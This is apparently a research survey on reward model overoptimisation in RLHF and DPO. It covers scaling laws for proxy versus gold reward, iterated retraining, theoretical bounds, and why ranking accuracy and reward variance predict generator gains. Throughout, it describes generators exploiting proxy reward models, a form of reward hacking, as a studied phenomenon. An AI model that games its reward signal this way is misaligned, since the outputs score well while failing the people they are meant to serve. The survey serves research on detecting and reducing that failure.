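Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the small datasets had simply given the proxies too few training steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same data barely changed the loss (0.684) and didn't change the gold score at all. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.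 The proxies were therefore limited by too little information, not too few training steps.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator overoptimised about as much as a smaller one, though it might be expected to be better at finding the proxy's mistakes. They compared generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

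This result is relevant to separately trained reward models because the 6-billion-parameter generator was 500 times the size of its reward model, and that difference in size didn't by itself make exploitation worse. The evidence is thin because the experiments compared only two generator sizes. They also used only GPT-3 models, so they don't cover a reward model that comes from a different starting model than the generator.

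The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting point, but it did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Stopping early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning runs.

### Refreshing the comparisons

If the proxy goes wrong because the generator has moved away from the training data, retraining it on new outputs should help. Gao and colleagues derived how much. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

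R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. It does nothing about the part of the shortfall that comes from plain noise, which is in α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four such rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest generator's answers to 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained with every method they tried. For most methods, gains levelled off after about three rounds. This is roughly how a logarithm would behave, since going from one round to two would add 0.69βd and going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

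The match is loose because the proxies improved over the rounds, so α and β presumably didn't stay constant. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all the rounds so far gave by far the best results. That set grows every round, so the improvement reflects more data as well as fresher data.

### The same fall without a separate reward model

In every experiment so far, the generator exploited a separate reward model with its own weights. If that separation caused the fall in gold reward, training the generator directly on the comparisons should prevent the fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on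 the Reddit summarisation data, with seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

All three methods produced the same rise and fall in win rate. Where the constraint was weak, win rates typically peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined while KL divergence kept growing. With win rate in place of gold reward, Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall but do not favour Gao's formula.

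Generator size did matter this time. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost at once, while the largest overoptimised less and, with IPO, hardly at all. This needn't conflict with what Gao and colleagues found. In DPO the generator is also the reward model, so a larger generator means a larger reward model, and larger reward models also overoptimised less in the earlier experiments. The smaller models' implicit rewards correlated more strongly with answer length, as one would expect from models that rely on simple features.

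GPT-4 judged these summaries but people had labelled the training data, so part of the decline could come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labellers. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removed that possibility by using one gold reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. With a weak KL constraint, DPO's performance still peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined.

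So overoptimisation can happen without a separate reward model. Separation may still be harmful when it is present, and Rafailov and colleagues say that the causes in the two settings may be distinct. In RLHF, the generator finds outputs that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, where no new outputs are scored during training, the problem is that the loss constrains only the answers in the dataset and doesn't determine how the remaining probability is spread over other answers.

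The smallest example has three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the generator does too. The generator can give each half the time, or it can give C almost always and A and B with the same tiny probability, even though neither label involves C. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

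Both routes rely on a fixed set of comparisons that covers a minute fraction of possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is consistent with this limited coverage causing the decline. They weighted each pair by how likely the current generator is to write its two answers, relative to the reference model, and capped the weights to stop them growing too large. With a weak constraint, this largely prevented the decline. But the method doesn't supply the missing comparisons. It avoids the harm from their absence because the weights shrink as the generator's answers move away from those in the data, so training gradually stops by itself, at a d of about 5.5.

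### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K can raise the average reward by at most

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit.

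The proof treats every answer's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution and bounds the gain in two ways. Take the data first. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The best anyone can do is to pick the top answer among those 2pM, or settle for an average one. Call the expected gain from this G. For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

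e^(tG) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives G ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimise the right-hand side gives G ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). This bound grows slowly because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare that even a perfect search through ten times as many answers finds only a slightly better one.

The limit from K has the same form. A generator with no information about the rewards gets the average reward. To do better, it must shift probability towards answers with higher rewards. With a KL budget of K, its gain over the average is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K).

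With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and K large enough not to matter, the gain is at most about 4.17 with 300,000 comparisons and 4.69 with three million, so ten times as many labels raise this limit by an eighth.

The bound also suggests how hard to optimise, since a budget much above ln(2pM) can't bring further gains. For 300,000 comparisons that is about 8.7, which best-of-N reaches at roughly 16,000 samples. For 3 million it is about 11, or 160,000 samples, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. It limits what the best possible method could gain, and real proxies can do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons and an ideal proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound.

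They tested the dependence on data with a modern version of Gao's design. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers from a 4-billion-parameter generator. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached on 128 new prompts. They optimised against the proxy either by best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples or by reweighting the same answers by proxy score, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning.

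With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The returns to more comparisons therefore diminish quickly.

The exact form is much less certain. A line in ln M explained 99.0% for that same proxy, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, although the two larger proxies favoured the square root. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95 or 96% and ln M did about as well as its square root. Each fit is based on ten trained proxies. As M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range.

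The proof and the experiment also differ in where the gain comes from. In the proof, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, so the gain comes entirely from answers that appeared in the comparisons. In the experiment, the proxies had seen none of the test prompts, so they gained only by generalising, which the parameter p represents only roughly. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the law more than the mechanism behind it. Gold rewards weren't normally distributed either, on the four prompts where their distribution was examined.

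Two features of the design limit how far the law applies. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so more data always meant more prompts, and adding labels to the same prompts might follow a different rule. The generator also never changed, since both methods only select among answers it had already written. Aouad and colleagues say that training the generator and using human preferences still need to be tested.

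### What a scalar gold standard leaves out

All the gold models here, like the proxies, are networks that give each answer one score, so there is always a score that agrees with the gold labels. A proxy can fall short because it had too few comparisons, its training went badly or its network is too small to copy the gold model. But these experiments can't show that human preferences are impossible to represent with a score.

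A gold model trained on the Condorcet cycle from the previous section would score A, B and C about equally. Its labels would not show the cycle, so a proxy that reproduced them perfectly would count as a complete success despite missing it. The gold model also averages over disagreements between groups of people, so its labels would not show those either.

Gold scores can also be wrong in simpler ways. On the riddle about holes and water, the 12-million-parameter proxy chose, from 30,000 samples, an answer describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counted it as an improvement, though few people would agree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between labels and what people actually want is a further source of overoptimisation that their setting doesn't capture, and they call it their main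 limitation.

They also worry that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to transfer. Their gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models, so the proxies probably had features that made the gold model easier to copy. The 2026 experiment reduces this resemblance by building the gold model on Llama and the proxies on Qwen, although both are still scalar. If the resemblance matters, these studies probably make preferences look easier to learn than they are.

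*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated annotators by prompting large language models to read two answers together and choose one, rather than give each a scalar score. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%). Yet training on its labels didn't reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels, whereas training on labels from a pool of 13 varied annotators, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, did. Matching the human agreement rate is evidently not enough to make a simulator realistic. Noise can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, since Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent labels. An annotator that compares answers directly could in principle also produce circular preferences. Researchers could then study that failure in simulation, provided they first checked that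 the circles resemble those of real people.

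## Experiments with simulated annotators: accuracy against separation of scores

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy because measuring it takes only a set of labelled pairs, whereas measuring how much gold reward a proxy can deliver takes a full training run for each proxy. They assume that the more accurate reward model will train the better generator. Researchers can check this assumption by using a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to grade the generators.

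### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on answers from RewardBench, a public benchmark. They then optimised a generator against the proxy and calculated

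(gold reward with the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward with the gold model − starting gold reward).

A value of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold model itself would have done.

Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 when the generator used best-of-N with 1,280 samples and at 0.64 when it trained with PPO, so it accounted for about 57% of the variation under best-of-N and 41% under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which slightly understates it, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy often gave quite different results. Developers choosing among several good reward models are usually comparing ones with similar accuracy.

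If a proxy with accuracy a differed from the gold model only by the normally distributed noise in the earlier example, each point of proxy reward would bring cos²(π(1 − a)) points of gold reward. That is about a tenth of a point at 60% accuracy, half a point at 75% and nine-tenths at 90%. The measured pairings included clear exceptions to this curve. Accuracies were similar for two gold models, but gold reward hardly fell with one, however hard the generator optimised, and fell for nearly every proxy with the other. Random noise can't explain a fall in gold reward, either here or in the overoptimisation curves.

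This design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. The ten reward models shared a starting model and a dataset and differed only in random label noise, which is close to the one kind of error that accuracy captures fully. In a further best-of-N test, Wen and colleagues varied how much of the data each reward model saw and found a much lower correlation than when they varied the underlying language model. The results are also unstable, since the rank correlation for PPO was 0.61 in the main experiment but 0.48 in a later comparison with the same reward models and again no KL penalty.

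How well accuracy predicts a generator's results also depends on the test pairs. For PPO, the most informative pairs compare an answer near the top of the gold ranking with a middling one, while for best-of-N they compare a middling answer with a poor one. This makes sense if PPO pushes the generator further, to where only the ordering of good answers still matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a larger effect from tuning one 8-billion-parameter generator with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the tuned generators' results, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%.

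Reward models with similar accuracy can even produce generators of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of computing a score from an added layer. They did about equally well on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator. On outside tests, however, one generator kept improving while the other's results collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score need not give a better generator, and that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking matters more. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

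### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better generators than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied how long each reward model trained, so that accuracy ranged from 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train the generators with PPO, and graded the generators with three further reward models. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best generators for all three qualities and at all three sizes of T5.

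The experiment doesn't establish why moderately accurate reward models did better, though Chen and colleagues think the most accurate ones led the generators to overfit. The graders' accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above those of the best reward models they were judging, so a generator may have done well because the grader's mistakes favoured it. Each task also has only one most accurate reward model and many moderate ones, so noise alone would often make a moderate one look best. Accuracy rose with training time, so anything else that changes during training, such as how widely the scores spread, could have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues also caution that they used one dataset, one family of generators and one reward model architecture.

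For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best generator gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward model. For factuality, its scores were less variable. These figures describe rewards over the whole of training, during which the generators diverged, so they can't show whether the spread of scores caused the improvement.

### Why similar scores slow training down

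Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, work out what the spread of scores should do. They define reward variance for a prompt x and a generator π as

Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

where y is an answer drawn from π and r̄(x) is the average score of such answers. This equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Answers that the generator almost never writes contribute almost nothing to it.

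Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights in the direction

E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · ∇ ln π(y|x)].

Each step changes the weights to make each answer more or less likely, in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. If every likely answer scores close to the average, these changes are all small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the combined step is at most √Var(x) times a quantity that doesn't depend on the reward. When this variance is small, the objective is nearly flat around the starting generator, even if a much better generator exists.

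A flat start needn't mean slow training if the slope soon gets steeper. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the slope can't grow quickly. Their first theorem concludes that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

C / (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(1/3).

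C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound applies to any reward, including the true one, because a generator whose weights have barely changed still behaves much as it did before. It holds for ordinary language models that write one token at a time, although the proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

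For example, three equally likely outputs might have true values of 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks them perfectly, with a variance of 0.000067. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. It reverses the top two, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly, but its variance is 0.127, about 1,900 times larger. The cube root of 1,900 is 12.4, so the lower bound on training time is about twelve times smaller with the second model.

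A lower bound only limits how fast training can go, but this example is small enough to calculate the speed directly. If each output has its own adjustable weight and there is no KL penalty, the average true value at first rises 35 times faster under the less accurate reward model. But training with that model eventually makes the generator always give the second-best output, which has a true value of 2, while training with the accurate model slowly leads it to the best output. Which reward model is better therefore depends on when training stops.

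*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. Confusing the two best outputs does no harm early in training, because both are better than average, but confusing the best with the worst would. The paper finds that a version of accuracy that accounts for how harmful errors are usually tracks the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy does, though sometimes still weakly.

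### Perfect accuracy can be arbitrarily slow

Razin and colleagues' other two theorems compare reward models. To do this, they must show that training with some reward models is fast, which is harder than showing that it is slow. They prove fast training only for tabular policies, which are generators that store a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. Such a generator learns nothing about an answer from similar answers, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its answers.

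According to one theorem, for any tabular starting generator, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores lie in a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model could rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training the generator with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting generator gives the good answer, provided the KL penalty is small enough.

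The "inaccurate" reward model is right about the only answer that training needs, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. A more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and at each level training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. The result about slow training depends only on the variance of the scores, so it also applies to ordinary language models if the scores are close together on all the training prompts, but there is no such extension of the result about fast training.

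The other theorem shows that different generators can need different reward models. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, a short one and a detailed one. One reward model gives the short answer 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for the detailed answer. A generator that writes the short answer 10% of the time has a reward variance of 0.36 under the first reward model. If it writes the detailed answer once in a million attempts, its variance under the second is 0.000004. For a generator with the two probabilities reversed, the variances are reversed too. Each reward model therefore trains one generator quickly and is nearly useless for the other, although both generators can start with the same average true reward.

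Best-of-N doesn't have these problems, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results better than their PPO results, though they attribute the difference to best-of-N being more stable.

### Changing the mixture of comparisons

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in where their comparisons came from. The generator was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold labels. For 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the training prompts, they replaced the answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with answers sampled from the generator. They made a sixth reward model by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved every ranking but removed most of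 the separation between scores on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

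The researchers first rescaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so these variances don't depend on the units of the scores. The total variance is therefore 1, and the figures in the table are roughly the share of variance between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward model, that share is only about a quarter. The other three-quarters is variance between prompts, which gives the generator no information about how to answer any of them.

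Training on the reward model with perfect rankings but shrunken scores raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward. But with longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, as the generator began to exploit their errors. The generator also reached any given level of gold reward with less KL divergence when trained on the accurate reward models.

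After one epoch, which covered half the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. On-policy accuracy correlated at −0.283 and off-policy accuracy at −0.507. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.940. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlations arise in a set of reward models that includes one built to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the generator, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

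The correlations are based on only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.834 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.98. Only the artificial reward model separates variance from on-policy accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, the two have a correlation of 0.999, so either could explain any advantage of the 100% mixture over the 0% mixture.

Further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter generator gave weaker results. The correlation between variance and gold gain was 0.41 in the closest repeat, 0.39 with a different gold model and 0.26 when the generator had first trained on UltraFeedback answers. In the last case, the trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance could account for little of the difference in gold gain. Combining variance with accuracy gave correlations of 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29, in the same order.

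The clearest practical result is the effect of the training data. The reward model trained without on-policy comparisons had the best off-policy accuracy of the five, so it would score highest on a benchmark of other systems' answers. Yet Razin and colleagues found that generators learned poorly from reward models with this profile, which also tended to cause reward hacking. All five had the same architecture and trained on the same number of prompts, so the weakness comes from the data mix, which can be changed. Fixing it also seems to require little sacrifice, since the 75% mixture kept nearly all the on-policy accuracy and variance of the 100% mixture, and its off-policy accuracy was ten points higher.

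### Public reward models on several generators

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models, trained by other groups, on six generators. In the table, "fine-tuned" generators had been trained on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, and "Instruct" generators are Meta's own chat versions. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the other rows give gains in gold reward after two epochs.

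| Generator | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
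| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best evidence that the right reward model depends on the generator comes from RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which ranked first for the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama and last for the Instruct version of the same model. But the three larger generators don't show this pattern. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also had the highest RewardBench score, ranked first for all of them, though its lead on the Instruct one was within the noise. Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have worked well for four of the six generators.

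RM-Gemma-2B separated scores well but was often wrong. It had the highest reward variance on every generator, but its on-policy accuracy was 64 to 68%, compared with 70 to 76% for the other three reward models. It also produced the largest gain in its own score on every generator. On Pythia-2.8B, its score rose by 0.583 while gold reward rose by only 0.094, the smallest gain of the four.

Sharing a starting model with the generator might also affect these results, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models work worse on generators built from a different one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model built on Llama was the best one for Pythia-2.8B.

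### Does rescaling the scores solve the problem?

Multiplying all the scores by a constant c multiplies their variance by c². In the idealised setting of the theorems, this corrects low variance if the scores are compressed uniformly. Multiplying 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 by 50 has the same effect as a learning rate 50 times higher, and without a KL penalty the generator learns 50 times faster.

In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, however, rescaling didn't change the trends. They point out that a real training run estimates its gradient from a few sampled answers, and that rescaling amplifies the noise in this estimate along with the signal. Adam, the optimiser they used throughout, is probably another reason. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it largely cancels any factor common to all the scores. The main remaining effect of rescaling is to weaken the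 KL penalty relative to the reward.

Multiplying all the scores by a single factor also can't correct uneven compression. In the reward model with shrunken scores, half the prompts kept a thousandth of their original signal, and a factor large enough to restore them would have made the other half a thousand times too strong. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance. This gave all the reward models the same average variance, so the first theorem no longer predicts any difference between them. Variance on the original scale still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, but only at 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. Average variance therefore can't be the only cause of the differences in speed, which may come partly from how the signal is distributed over prompts.

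Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, rescales scores separately for each prompt. It samples several answers, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test of public reward models with GRPO on the three smallest generators, the best reward model again varied between generators, but less clearly. GRM-Gemma-2-2B led on Pythia-1B with a gain of 0.131, against 0.101 for the runner-up. On the fine-tuned Llama, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B had previously led, the differences between the four reward models were within the noise.

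Their implementation sampled two answers per prompt, and with only two answers, GRPO's rescaling discards the size of the gap between their scores. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Apart from the KL term, the generator then learns only from which answer scored higher. This prevents compressed scores from slowing learning, but it gives a meaningless difference between two equally good answers as much weight as a large and reliable one, so the reward model's accuracy on near ties matters more.

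Developers can also choose prompts for which the reward model gives well-separated scores. *MMR1* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, complements Razin and colleagues' bound. It proves that, for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the expected improvement in the learned reward from a training step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It also extends the analysis to GRPO and samples high-variance prompts more often during training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the same idea to open-ended instructions, using the variance among a generator's answers as a sign of whether it can still learn from a prompt. Neither approach requires changing the reward model, but a prompt can also have high variance because the reward model scores its answers erratically, as RM-Gemma-2B's results suggest.

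## Matched comparisons of separate reward models with generators' own scores

A generator trained by DPO already scores answers through the probabilities it gives them, so a separate reward model is worth training only if its scores are better or a generator learns more from them. Researchers test this by training both kinds of scorer from the same starting model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The separate model has usually done better, whereas it should do worse if moving the preference out of the generator loses something that the generator's own probabilities would keep. Researchers disagree about why it does better.

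### Early evidence from ranking accuracy

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. They tested every reward model on unseen pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others, which covered chat, question answering and summarisation. On their own datasets, the explicit models averaged 76.6% accuracy and the implicit ones 76.7%. On the other datasets, the averages were 66.3% and 63.5%. The explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of those comparisons, by at most 7 points.

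The implicit model sometimes scored higher than the explicit one. When Lin and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the smallest of the three training sets, the implicit model scored 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit model scored 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led by about 6 and 7 points.

The training wasn't perfectly matched either. Lin and colleagues tuned each type of model for accuracy on familiar data, so the explicit models made one pass over the data, while the implicit ones made two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods at their best, but it also helps explain why the two types were about equally accurate on familiar data.

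In a further test, the difference affected how much a generator improved. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter generator already trained with DPO, had it write several answers to each new prompt, and trained it again with DPO on the best and worst of them. They ran two rounds of this with the explicit model choosing the best and worst answers, and two rounds with the implicit model choosing them. The generator's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The generator learned from its own answers in both cases, so training on fresh answers alone can't explain the larger gain.

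### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues had proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same generator if certain assumptions hold, and they designed their experiments around this result. They used Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and the Reddit summarisation data. After supervised training on about 117,000 summaries, they used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways.

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training a generator. The first was ordinary DPO, which they call offline because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. For the second, they trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same supervised checkpoint and adding a single layer. The generator then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the generator with the DPO loss on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. They call this online DPO,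 although the generator wrote all its summaries before training began. Both procedures used the same loss, settings and number of steps. GPT-4o compared the generators' summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
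| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO led offline DPO by about six points at both sizes. With 600 posts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about two points, so the lead is probably real, but the order of the last two figures for the larger model may not be. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and reported a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. This is nearly twice the gap in the revised version's main results, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

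For the smaller model (third and fifth rows), offline DPO had already used every comparison, and a second pass over them added only 2.5 points. Training the generator on rankings from a reward model fitted to those same comparisons added 9.6 points, with no new human labels. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that DPO had not taught the generator.

The spread of the reward model's scores can't explain the lead, because the DPO loss uses only the order of the two summaries. The lead also doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgments. In the first version, Swamy and colleagues calculated the training objective itself, which combines fit to the human comparisons with distance from the reference model, and a round of online DPO improved that too.

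However, this comparison changes the training summaries as well as the scorer. Offline DPO trained on arbitrary pairs of summaries from many sources, while online DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries from the generator itself. Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap, and some of their tests help separate the effects of these differences.

### Fresh answers, regularisation and wider data

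One explanation is that a generator learns more from judgements of its own answers. Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the data processing inequality, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons can't add information about what people prefer. With unlimited computing power, one could work out the best generator from that reward model without sampling anything. This argument is sound about information, but little follows from it about training in practice, where a generator takes a limited number of imperfect steps.

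Swamy and colleagues address that point under a separate hypothesis, that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. If this explained the gap, adding more redundant data should help. To test this, they added the posts from the supervised dataset, which they say nearly tripled the number of prompts, and had the reward model rank summaries of those posts too. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The additional redundant samples hardly helped, but the first 93,000 pairs might already have supplied most of the benefit.

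Another explanation for the gap is that offline DPO can apply its KL penalty only through the answers in its dataset, which is also why it can overoptimise without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods therefore need comparisons covering a wider range of answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They cite earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and methods that do well without a reference model. They also point out that their own online and offline runs used the same penalty, but this is their weakest argument, because the same formula restrains a generator more effectively when the pairs consist of answers it writes itself.

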